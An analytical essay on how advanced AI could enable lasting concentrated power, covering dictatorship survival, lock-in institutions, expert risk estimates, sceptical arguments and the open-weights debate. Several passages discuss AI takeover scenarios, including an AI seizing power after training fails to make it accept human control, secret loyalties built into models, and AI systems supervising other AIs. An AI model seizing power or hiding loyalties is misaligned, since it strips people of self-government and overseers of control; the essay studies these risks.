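The economist Bryan Caplan thinks a dictator's death matters even if the regime survives it. On Econlib in 2005, previewing a book chapter, he noted that the Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao's death. He concluded that the most dangerous technology would be one that solved the problem of succession.

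Later research seems at first to contradict him. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) reports Frantz and Kendall-Taylor's study of all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87% of cases, the regime survived through the following year. According to Good Authority, coups occurred in 6% of the years in which a dictator died, compared with 32% when a dictator left in another way.

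But the Communist parties of Stalin and Mao also stayed in power after the two men died, and Caplan's point is that they governed differently. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz likewise find that repression tends to ease in the five years after a leader goes, especially after a long period of personal rule. Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism* argues that a brutal dictator gets rid of everyone nearly as ruthless as he is, leaving only milder people to succeed him. North Korea may be an exception because its rulers can train their own sons.

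Choosing an heir is also dangerous for dictators. In 2019, after 29 years as president of Kazakhstan, Nursultan Nazarbayev handed the office to a man he had picked and stayed on as chairman of the Security Council. During mass protests in January 2022, his successor forced him out of that post and arrested some of his allies.

A dictator with advanced AI might avoid the problem by leaving an AI in charge with instructions to continue his policies. He might also live much longer if AI speeds up medical research. Nyrup reports in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that the average age of dictators has already risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed around 55.

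The researcher Anders Sandberg has estimated that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power for only four more years. Most dictators lose power long before old age, but many established ones die in office, so the average is less reassuring about them. If AI protected a ruler from his colleagues and subjects, old age might be the main thing that could still remove him.

### Colleagues, crowds and shortages

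The Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fell in 1989 for several reasons at once. After nearly a decade of severe shortages, riots broke out in the town of Timișoara. He called a rally in Bucharest to condemn them, but the crowd of about 100,000 turned on him. He promised higher salaries, and when that failed he ordered the security forces to clear the square. The protests spread across the country, and the army refused to go on using force. Soldiers arrested him within three days and shot him after a summary trial.

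Economic failure made Romanians angry, but the army's refusal decided the outcome. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz find a similar pattern among long-ruling leaders. Those who died in office generally had colleagues who agreed on using repression. In Guinea, for instance, Lansana Conté put down protests in 2007 by firing on the crowds, killing at least 30 people, and remained president until his death. Before other leaders fell, senior allies had often deserted them.

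Obedient AI soldiers and officials would remove most of this danger. Shortages would also threaten a ruler less if machines supplied his income and his army. But he could still ruin himself through bad decisions. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz observe that long-ruling leaders surround themselves with "yes men", lose touch with the public and make mistakes. An AI adviser could tell a dictator unwelcome truths, but a dictator who punishes his ministers for bad news may not want such an adviser.

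A small group that shares power could also split. The members might trust their machines but not one another, and each would want the final say over the machines' instructions. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman suggest that the rivals could negotiate a compromise, design AI systems that are loyal to it, and give those systems the weapons to enforce it. Dictatorships would then have an independent authority that makes the powerful keep their agreements, which Svolik says they lack. But every member would first have to be sure that nobody had built a secret loyalty into the systems, and the group would have to reach this agreement before one member betrayed the others.

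### Rivals abroad

Foreign powers rarely remove dictators, but they affect dictatorships in other ways. Caplan describes a dilemma for totalitarian states, which try to control every part of life. They need future leaders who believe in the system, but they also have to keep up with freer countries, which exposes those future leaders to foreign ideas and to evidence that people abroad live better. He thinks this is why Soviet party members lost faith.

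This dilemma would be less serious for a regime that relied on AI officials, because they would not want what Western shops sell. A foreign military threat would be harder to deal with, because even a regime that wants nothing to change has to accept some change if its neighbours keep inventing better weapons. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the example of Japan, which almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

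The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a world without such neighbours a singleton. *What is lock-in* gives his definition, a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Both a democratic world government and a global dictatorship would qualify. The term applies however the agency treats people, as long as no independent power can stop it.

For this reason, Caplan considers movement towards world government the greatest political danger. He fears people might create one to protect themselves from some other disaster. In a passage he later quoted on Econlib (2008), he warned those who want countries to unite against threats to humanity that "unification itself is the greater threat". A country with a large enough lead in AI might also dominate the world without anyone's agreement.

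Several dictatorships with powerful AI could leave one another in power for a long time, especially if war would destroy them all. But their rivalry would force each to keep adopting new technology, and each might one day lose a war. This would make it much harder for any one of them to preserve its system for thousands of years.

### From decades to ages

If a regime has the same chance of collapse every year, an average life of 16 years corresponds to an annual chance of about 6%. The table shows what would happen if AI cut that chance by a factor of ten or a hundred.

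| Chance of collapse each year | Chance of lasting 50 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 5% | Practically none |
| 0.6% | 74% | 0.2% |
| 0.06% | 97% | 55% |

Cutting a dictatorship's yearly risk of losing power by 90% would turn most short dictatorships into long ones, but it would hardly ever produce one that lasted a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime would need a yearly risk of about one in 1.4 million, so it would have to be safe from almost everything, including dangers nobody has thought of.

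Researchers once had little to support the idea that any society could be so stable. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky admitted that his discussion of societies lasting billions of years was "pretty hand-wavy". In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in much more detail that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They don't claim that anyone will build them.

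Their argument begins with how to preserve a goal exactly. A written constitution cannot cover every case, and once its writers are dead, nobody can ask them what they meant. But a ruler could store an AI that understood his wishes in detail, and his successors could start it up whenever they faced a new question. Damage to the stored files would not matter much if there were several copies. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of an error at a particular point, and a repair program accepts whatever most of the copies contain, the chance that the majority is wrong is about one in 3,400 with three copies and one in 100,000 with five. The program can then replace the faulty copies before more damage builds up.

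Even with perfect storage, an AI's goals might change while it is working, because it has to learn about a changing world and what it learns might alter them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest often resetting AI systems to an earlier state that the institution has already tested. For important decisions, the institution could start several fresh copies, brief each one differently, and see whether they agree. Other AI systems would supervise those that had been running for a long time. An institution that was still worried could forbid research in philosophy, or stop technological progress altogether.

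They then consider outside threats, assuming that the institution already dominates the world militarily and economically. It could keep copies of its AI systems across the globe, so that no local disaster would destroy them all. It could also afford to have an AI watch every person. They estimate that renting chips with at least as much computing power as a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022, and they expect that price to fall a long way.

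Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are fairly confident about storing goals and fighting off threats, but less confident about keeping AI systems loyal. This caution seems right, because extra copies of an AI system protect against independent errors but not against a flaw that all the copies share. If there is a one in 10,000 chance that some argument or software bug corrupts every copy at once, adding a thousand copies will not reduce that chance. The three also worry that a cyberattack could do worldwide damage if one institution controlled everything.

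Rulers may not want to lock in their current opinions, either, because people change their minds. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that perhaps almost nobody would choose to build an institution that its founders could never alter. A ruler could keep the right to change the instructions himself, but then the system would be only as stable as his views. If he died and left that right to a committee, the committee could split.

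Past predictions of permanent rule have also been wrong. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. In *1984*, George Orwell imagined a state that watched its citizens through screens in their homes. Francis Fukuyama notes in *Our Posthuman Future* that personal computers and the internet instead helped people watch their governments, and that the Soviet empire began to collapse five years after the date in Orwell's title. China's use of facial recognition makes Fukuyama's example less comforting, but the failed predictions are still a good reason to distrust confident claims about the next thousand years.

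Evidence from past regimes is weaker for a world where AI can replace people, because those regimes all depended on ageing leaders and human soldiers. The evidence supports premise 4 well if "last" means several decades. The claim that control could last thousands or millions of years needs much more, including control of the whole world and AI systems that almost never fail. However, a regime would not need all this at the start. It could secure itself for 50 years and use that time to secure itself for another 500.

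### Why it would be a catastrophe if people survived

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but remains stuck in a terrible form. Such a dystopia might come about because a few people impose it, because most people mistakenly want it, or because competition pushes everyone into something nobody wants. Permanent rule by a small group would usually be the first kind of dystopia.

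Ord's definition counts what people could have achieved as well as what they suffer. If a world government had made its laws permanent in 1750, many people would have lived tolerable lives, but slavery might never have ended. We probably have moral blind spots too, and a permanent regime would preserve those of its founders. If the regime also controlled everything beyond Earth that people might one day reach, the loss could be enormous even if everyone alive had enough to eat.

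A tyranny that fell after 40 years could still be a catastrophe by any ordinary standard, though it would not normally be an existential one, because people could rebuild afterwards. According to *The totalitarian threat*, the chapter Caplan eventually published, totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. Premise 5 can therefore be true even if the strongest version of premise 4 is false.

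Caplan also argues that those governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used the rest to try to turn selfish people into willing servants of the state. This weakens the hope that a ruler with nothing to fear would be gentle. If he wanted to remake people in the same way, greater security would make it easier for him to try.

### Rule by a person or by an AI

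Tom Davidson's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, 2025), which he calls a rough research note, questions the view, held by many people who worry about advanced AI, that a human in charge would be much better than a machine. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, whereas developers try to reward AI only for good behaviour. Developers can also watch an AI in training far more closely than anyone can watch a child. Davidson therefore expects a typical AI to live up to human moral standards better than a typical person does.

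But a typical person does not try to take over the world. Suppose we score the values of people and AI systems from 0 to 10, and only those who score below 4 would seize power. Nine people in ten score 5 and the tenth scores 3. Nine AI systems in ten score 9 and the tenth scores 1. The AI systems score much higher on average (8.2 against 4.8), but an AI that seized power would have worse values than a person who did. Davidson accepts that AI values are harder to predict than human ones, and that this makes an AI takeover more worrying.

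Davidson doubts, though, that bad values are the main reason an AI would seize power. Its training would have failed to make it accept human control, but might still have made it care about people. A person who seizes power is likely to be unusually ruthless and self-obsessed, and may enjoy cruelty or want revenge. Davidson sees less reason for an AI to be cruel or vengeful. He also expects a superintelligent AI to make fewer disastrous mistakes, though a human ruler who took its advice could avoid them too. He leans towards thinking that rule by AI would be less bad than rule by such a person.

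Davidson also gives several reasons why he might be wrong. Developers may increasingly train AI on automated tasks, such as writing software, that reward it for finishing the job rather than for being kind. An AI with the resulting goals might use the future for something of almost no value to anyone. But most people like friendship, love and games, and even a nasty dictator would probably let some of these continue. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people on the forum had already considered the question and thought human takeover was probably better in expectation.

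These views are hard to decide between because nobody knows what goals an AI that seized power would have. The comparison matters to anyone choosing which danger to work on first. Premise 5 does not depend on it, since rule by one person could be a catastrophe even if rule by an AI would be a bigger one.

### Generosity, peace and consent

A ruler with vast wealth could be generous at little cost to himself. If AI made the world economy a thousand times larger and he gave away only 1% of its output, everybody else would share ten times as much as the whole world produces today. Davidson notes that he would also have little left to gain by mistreating people. This is the best argument against premise 5, but it depends on the ruler being at least slightly kind, and the struggle for power may have selected someone who isn't. Even if he were kind, he would still decide what happened to the other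 99% of output.

Some concentration of power might also prevent war. Clarke and Whittlestone argue that rivals who cannot cooperate have to spend part of their resources on staying competitive, or others will overtake them. A single world authority could end arms races, and if the alternative were a war that killed billions, even an unpleasant authority might be the lesser evil. But it would need only enough power to stop such a war. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that a lasting institution could have a narrow purpose, such as enforcing a ban on certain weapons or ensuring that decisions continue to be made democratically. It could be impossible to overthrow by force and still have to obey the voters. It would be difficult, though, to give an authority enough force to disarm everyone else without also giving it enough to ignore its limits.

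Finally, many people think it is wrong to rule others without their consent, even if the people being ruled live well. The philosopher Philip Pettit and others in the republican tradition use the example of a slave whose kind master never beats him and lets him do as he likes. They argue that the slave is still not free, because the master could change his mind tomorrow and nobody would stop him. The subjects of a generous dictator would be in the same position. On this view, the dictator wrongs them by having the power to crush them, even if he never uses it.

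Citizens of democracies can vote a government out and campaign to change the constitution, even though they never exactly consented to their governments, since most were born under them. If a dictator locked in his rule, their children and grandchildren could do neither. This objection would hold even if opinion polls found most people content, because the regime might have shaped their opinions, and if they later changed their minds, they would have no way to act on it.

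## How likely experts think it is, and the case for doubt

A catastrophe on this scale would deserve attention even if it were unlikely, and some of the people who have tried to estimate its probability think it is fairly likely. Their estimates rest mostly on judgement, because no small group has ever controlled the world and there are no past cases to count. Forecasters have also estimated the probability of different things, so their numbers are easy to misread.

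### A 23% chance, on two conditions

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post that Forethought's newsletter carried in November, gives a detailed estimate. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers achieve operator alignment.

To reach this figure, nonplus divided the danger into routes and estimated the probability of each. The estimates combine gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings about smaller questions, and their ranges are wide.

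Most of the risk involves a head of government. One of the two largest risks is that a dictatorship overtakes the democracies in AI. The dictatorship would first have to catch up in models and compute, then get far enough ahead to dominate countries with nuclear weapons. The other is that the head of a democratic government teams up with a leading AI company. Together they would have legal authority and the technology, but they would still have to get past the courts, the legislature and the company's rivals.

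Routes in which a company leader acts without a head of government add up to only about 8%. The main obstacle is that the company's own government can see it becoming too powerful and stop it. If nonplus is right, Hinton's warning, which focused on the owners of AI, left out about two-thirds of the danger, although owners would also be partners in the alliance between a president and a company.

The 8% figure may be too low. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that as criminals and foreign armies use AI, police forces and militaries will increasingly need AI to keep up, until every country's military depends on it completely. A government in that position might notice that its supplier was becoming too powerful but need the supplier's systems to do anything about it. Cotra also notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within a few months of one another in mid-2026,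 so governments were not yet in that position. If the company-only routes were twice as likely as nonplus thinks and nothing else changed, the total would rise from 23% to about 31%.

The 23% assumes that both conditions hold. If there is a 50% chance that they will, this risk contributes about 12% overall. The table applies the same calculation to three invented people who all accept the 23%.

| Person | Chance of superintelligence this century | Chance that it obeys its operators | Overall contribution |
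|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts that superintelligence is coming | 30% | 80% | 6% |
| Expects AI to escape control | 90% | 20% | 4% |
| Expects powerful, obedient AI | 90% | 80% | 17% |

Someone who doubts that superintelligence is coming and someone who expects it to escape control end up with similar numbers for different reasons. The second person's row of the table implies a 72% chance of superintelligence that nobody controls, so that person is not an optimist. Better alignment research would reduce that chance, but it would also make the 23% apply more often.

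The estimate also omits some forms of extreme power concentration. It covers control of humanity's whole future, so it does not count a dictator who uses AI to become impossible to remove in one country. It leaves out a ruling group of 200 as well. The chance that at least one society ends up under such rule must therefore be higher than the estimate.

Another post on the same forum, *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, puts the probability that the world is heading for stable autocracy by default at more than 50%. Its author argues that public awareness, legislation and democratic pressure would not work fast enough if AI displaced workers at a realistic speed, and presents a simulation in which the opportunity to intervene closes around 2027. The author also expects the post to be wrong in specific ways. The simulation's result depends on the assumptions chosen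 about job losses and politics.

### A survey of 272 experts

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed a much larger group, 272 AI experts, about 24 risks over the following five years for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which people give ratings and reasons anonymously, see what the others wrote, and can then revise their answers. This should clear up misunderstandings about definitions and keep well-known participants from using their status to sway the others.

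The experts spread their probabilities over five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). They did this first for a future in which companies and governments take no further measures against AI risks, and then for one in which they take practical, cost-effective ones. These are the five risks that the experts rated most severe without further measures:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by late 2030 (95% interval) | Chance with practical measures |
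|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The order of the five means little, because their severity scores differ by no more than 0.05. The intervals measure how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far the experts might be from the truth.

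The experts estimated that practical measures would cut the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics, meaning a careless race between developers or states, by more than half. For power centralisation, they estimated a cut of only about two-fifths. One participant called centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because those who develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. However, the researchers did not specify the measures, so each expert may have imagined different ones.

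An 18% chance of catastrophe in five years is less alarming than it sounds next to a 23% chance this century, because the survey defines catastrophe much more broadly. Its definition includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy around the world. The financial threshold is the lowest, since $100 billion is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. A monopoly that overcharged its customers by $25 billion a year would meet it within five years, even if a court could break the company up immediately afterwards.

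The survey's description of power centralisation also includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits and greater inequality, so an expert who gave a high probability may have been thinking of a dictator or only of very rich shareholders. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to measure, and that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The survey therefore supports the claim that experts expect serious harm from concentrated AI, but it provides very little evidence about the chance of permanent rule by a small group.

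The choice of experts may also have raised the numbers. They estimated severity only for risks in their own area of expertise, and people often study a danger because they already think it is serious. Many of the participants also co-wrote the paper, although the core team collected the answers anonymously. A separate question partly avoids this problem because all the experts were asked to pick the three of the 24 risks that worried them most. Power centralisation came second, chosen by 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5%. The concern is therefore common among AI experts generally, though more than three-quarters did not pick it.

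### Slow institutions

Many sceptics accept that AI will become very capable but doubt that it will change who holds power so quickly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which took several decades to transform the economy. Factory owners gained little at first when they replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building and the work to suit, which took a generation.

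Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Fast progress in the laboratory speeds up only invention. Hospitals, courts and armies adopt new technology slowly because mistakes can do serious harm, and because they have rules, unions and habits. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in charge of AI, and more and more jobs to consist of directing and checking it.

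If they are right, the argument for extreme power concentration is much weaker. A would-be dictator needs AI that is already doing the work of the army, the police and the tax office, not just capable of it. Suppose robots became good enough to replace soldiers in 2030 but took until 2055 to do so. Americans would hold six presidential elections in that time, and for most of it the army would still contain people who could refuse an unlawful order. Legislators could also learn from the failures of the first robot soldiers when writing the rules for them.

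Their view allows for continued progress in AI, so a new model's impressive test scores are not evidence against it. They are also sceptical about uncontrollable superintelligence, but that doubt does not weaken the case that obedient AI could be dangerous.

Governments may be especially slow to hand their work to AI because much of it is open-ended. Nobody can check an AI's choice of budget or its judgment of a general's loyalty the way a computer checks a proof. But a dictatorship may not need to be good at open-ended work, since many have survived for decades with incompetent officials. It does need to identify protesters and have its orders followed, and AI can already do some of the identifying.

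Slow adoption is also less reassuring if it is uneven. An AI company can start using its new model the day it finishes training, while a ministry spends three years on procurement. Meanwhile, the company gets better at research, lobbying and hacking, and the ministry falls further behind the company it is supposed to regulate. A ruler can also order the police to adopt a system that no hospital would accept. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument gives more reason to doubt a sudden change across the whole economy than a change in the few institutions that hold weapons and make decisions.

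Some governments say they will move quickly to adopt AI. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, reports that the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years, and that a Russian minister said AI could replace half of the country's officials. Such announcements are easy to make, and governments have long delivered computer projects late.

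### The dictator's engineers

Gunitsky has a different reason for doubt, which he developed with the security expert Bruce Schneier. Dictators must choose between able subordinates, who might overthrow them, and loyal ones, who govern badly. AI systems seem to offer ability without disloyalty, but for the foreseeable future somebody has to build, maintain and retrain them, and the ruler cannot judge that person's work. Engineers could decide which threats he sees, delay a warning by a few hours, or make the cameras fail while a rival marches on the capital. The dictator would then depend on fewer people than before and understand less of what they did.

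Russia already treats such people as hard to replace. When computer specialists began to leave after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, the government let technology workers defer military service and subsidised their mortgages. A regime may need only a few engineers to run an AI system, but it cannot know in advance which ones, so it has to keep many happy.

Ordinary officials can resist as well. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records in more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored.

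Most dictatorships would also have to rent the best AI from abroad. In June 2026 the American government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched them off for every customer until the government lifted the restriction at the end of the month. A king who had replaced his officials with copies of an American model could suddenly lose his whole civil service. This dependence makes most autocracies less likely to overtake the democracies, but it doesn't apply to China, whose companies build their own models.

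These are good reasons to expect trouble for automated dictatorships, but that trouble would not necessarily free their people. If the engineers remove the dictator, they may take his place. If a foreign supplier can switch off the AI that a government relies on, the supplier's own government gains power over that country. The argument also depends on AI continuing to need human engineers, and Gunitsky mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that the systems would soon run themselves.

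Others doubt that AI favours dictators as much as people assume. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) accepts that AI gives authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency, but argues that it also helps activists organise and makes corruption much harder to hide. Exposing corruption weakens a ruler only if somebody can act on it, so exposure helps most where courts, elections or mass protests still have some force.

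### Guesses multiplied by guesses

Even someone who finds the scenarios plausible may distrust the numbers, because small changes in the probability given to each premise greatly change the estimate. If each of the five premises has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is about 33%. At 70% each, it falls by about half, to 17%, and at 60% it falls to 8%. Hardly anybody can tell whether their confidence in a claim about politics in 2040 should be 70% or 80%.

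Errors in the estimates for each route may not cancel out when the estimates are added up, because the routes share assumptions. If armies need human officers for another 50 years, the estimates for a president, a general and a company leader are all too high. The estimates can also be too low, because a forecaster may overlook that a group which has achieved the early steps is probably strong enough to achieve the later ones, and nobody can include a route they haven't thought of. This criticism is therefore a reason to treat 23% as very uncertain, but not to think the true figure is lower.

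The record of AI forecasters slightly favours the sceptics. The main example in *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) is Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021. He correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots, then models that reason in notes to themselves, then agents. He was mostly wrong about politics and culture. He expected a bigger surge in AI propaganda than occurred, an internet split into ideological camps, and AI that shifted people's political views. *AI 2027*, a later scenario he co-wrote, has been roughly on track technically, but it predicted that China would bring its AI laboratories together by mid-2026. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were still competing in December.

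Nardo's explanation is that a forecaster can extend the trend in computing power on a graph, but has no such graph for how the public will respond to an accident or whether Washington and Beijing will negotiate. Most of the routes in nonplus's estimate depend on questions like these. The mistakes were also mostly overestimates of how fast AI would change politics, though one forecaster's record is a small sample.

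*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) avoids giving a probability. It examines how a process that begins with AI might end in extinction, collapse or permanent disempowerment, which it defines as humanity losing meaningful influence over its long-term future with no realistic way to regain it. In the sequence it describes for disempowerment, people hand important decisions to AI, lose meaningful control over them, and then lose the means of recovering that control. Each step needs its own evidence. Delegation alone does not prove that people will lose the means of recovering control, because they may still be able to replace the systems or change the institutions that use them.

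The same standard applies to concentrated ownership, which does not by itself prove that everyone else has lost control for good. Someone who predicts lasting rule by a few has to explain why every means of recovery would fail. Kulveit and colleagues explain part of this by arguing that the means of recovery depend on one another. Voters might use the state to protect their economic power, but companies that profit from replacing workers would spend their growing wealth on influencing the state and public opinion. If that succeeded, the companies would grow richer and could buy more influence. The mechanism is coherent, but the AI industry's poor return on its election spending in 2026 suggests that it does not yet work reliably.

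A defender of numerical estimates can reply that governments have to decide how much to spend on prevention, with or without a number. If nonplus's figure were ten times too high, the risk would still be 2.3% under the same conditions, which most people would consider intolerable for the permanent loss of self-government. Separate estimates for each route also let critics see where they disagree. Someone who thinks companies are more dangerous than governments can change one number and leave the rest alone. But the figures cannot support fine comparisons, such as a claim that this risk is slightly greater than another with a probability of 15%.

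### What would change minds

The Emirates' plan to have AI agents run half of federal operations by 2028 is an early test of how slowly institutions change. If the plan meets that target and leaves far fewer officials who could refuse an order, sceptics should doubt that states need decades to adopt AI. People who expect fast adoption should allow more time for other governments too if Emirati officials still check and sign nearly everything the agents produce.

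Armies matter more to this risk than government ministries do. It would be a bad sign if a country put large numbers of armed robots under commanders who could use them without anyone else's agreement, and worse if the robots answered only to the head of government. If an army had capable robots for ten years and still relied on human officers to approve attacks, that would support the sceptics. Laws requiring robots to refuse certain orders would lower the risk, provided that someone independent could test whether the robots complied.

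For the routes that involve companies, the main sign to watch is whether developers keep selling their best models. If they still do so after AI has automated most of the research, believers should become less worried. If one developer pulled a year ahead and stopped selling, sceptics could no longer rely on competition. Reliable methods for finding secret loyalties in AI models would greatly weaken a company leader's position, but they would do little against a president who openly asked for loyalty.

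## Whether to spread powerful AI widely or keep it closely held

Most precautions against the misuse of AI leave fewer people in control of it. For example, a model that can help a laboratory design a vaccine may also help somebody design a virus. The developer can guard against this by keeping the model on its own computers and monitoring what users ask for, but the developer then decides who may use the model and for what. If it publishes the weights (the model's trained parameters), people can use the model without its permission, including anyone trying to design a virus.

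### The quarrel of October 2023

In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, said that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. He added that lobbyists used that fear to argue for laws that would badly damage open-source developers (Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight*, 2023).

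Yann LeCun made a fuller case in a post to someone who shared Hinton's fears. DailyAI dates the post to 29 October, and the forum thread *Regulate Us!* reproduces the text. LeCun wrote that if the "fear-mongering campaigns" succeeded, governments would regulate open-source AI out of existence and "a small number of companies will control AI". He expected AI to become the store of all human knowledge and culture, so a few firms on the American West Coast and in China would control people's "entire digital diet". He wanted AI that people everywhere could contribute to, as they do to Wikipedia. He accepted regulation of products but not of research.

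Hinton replied to Ng that his leaving Google to speak freely about the threat did not fit the theory of a big-tech conspiracy. LeCun answered that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business by banning open research. According to VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate*, LeCun also granted that some company leaders were "genuinely worried about existential risk", but thought they were wrong to believe that only they could be trusted with the technology.

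Hinton's reply answers Ng but not LeCun, because lobbyists can use a warning even if it is sincere. Meta, LeCun's employer at the time, had an interest too. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* suggests that Meta hoped its open models would become an operating system for AI, as Android is for phones, and that it could then sell services on top of them. But the article also points out that LeCun could have worked almost anywhere, so he probably meant what he said. He has since left Meta and still thinks the warnings are overblown.

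LeCun's forecast was only half right. By the end of 2026 only three companies sold the best AI, but no general ban on open models had come, so the cost of building such AI can concentrate the market even without regulation. LeCun also argued that AI would be safe because people would set its objectives and guardrails. This may be a good answer to the fear of runaway machines, but a small group trying to seize power would need an AI that faithfully pursues its owners' objectives.

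### Hinton's case against open weights

Hinton had taken the other side months earlier. After a lecture in Cambridge in May 2023, he told Tech Monitor that open source "enables more crazies to do crazy things" with AI. He thought that if the technology was going to be dangerous, it might be better for "a few big companies" to develop it, preferably in several countries, and to work out how to control it.

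When LeCun asked whether open source could have stopped Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, Hinton wrote, "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer." LeCun replied that AI was designed to make people smarter, not to wipe out cities (Benzinga's *'Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too'*). Hinton made the comparison again in February 2024, when he urged regulators to stop companies from releasing large models. He said releasing them was "like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an electronics chain, because bad actors could then fine-tune the models for their own purposes (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, 2024, *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says*).

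His reasoning is partly about cost. According to R&D World's account of his views, training a large model can cost more than $100 million, and few criminals have that much. Someone who downloads a finished model pays only to adapt it. Removing its safeguards has also become easier. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered to stop refusing requests, compared with about 600 in 2024.

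The law professor Lawrence Lessig, who represented a group of OpenAI whistleblowers, also rejects the idea that openness makes AI safer as it has made software safer. In Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, he calls the argument "obviously fallacious" and makes the same comparison with nuclear weapons, though he thought the models of the time were unlikely to pose much risk. The comparison fits an AI that could help start a pandemic, but it fits most models poorly because they have everyday uses that nuclear weapons lack. It also raises a problem for anyone worried about concentrated power, because keeping nuclear weapons to a few governments has given those governments a great advantage over all the others.

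Hinton's position can fit the warning he signed in October 2023 about AI "in the hands of a few powerful actors" if governments stay stronger than the companies. He wanted several companies in different countries rather than one, someone to force them to work on safety, and high taxes on the rich. A government that can do all this has little to fear from a few big AI companies. But his plan offers no protection if the government is the danger, because a president who wants loyal AI would need to persuade or threaten only a few chief executives.

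### Where the positions stood in 2026

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the Trump administration considered acting against open models, including by sanctioning Chinese laboratories accused of copying American models (Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). On 24 July, technology companies published a letter against restricting open-weight models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says open models strengthen cybersecurity and speed up innovation (Combs, *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open-weight AI models*, 2026). Nvidia also has a commercial interest, because it dominates the market for AI chips. Google and OpenAI signed the letter even though they sell closed models. Anthropic was the only frontier developer to decline (Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, 2026).

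Three days later Amodei published Anthropic's position. He opposed a ban, called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good", and admitted that a ban would protect companies like his from competition. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips for China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He most feared that an authoritarian government would build the strongest AI and use it for permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He pointed out that such a government could train a model in secret and give it only to its army and secret police, so rules about publishing weights would not prevent this.

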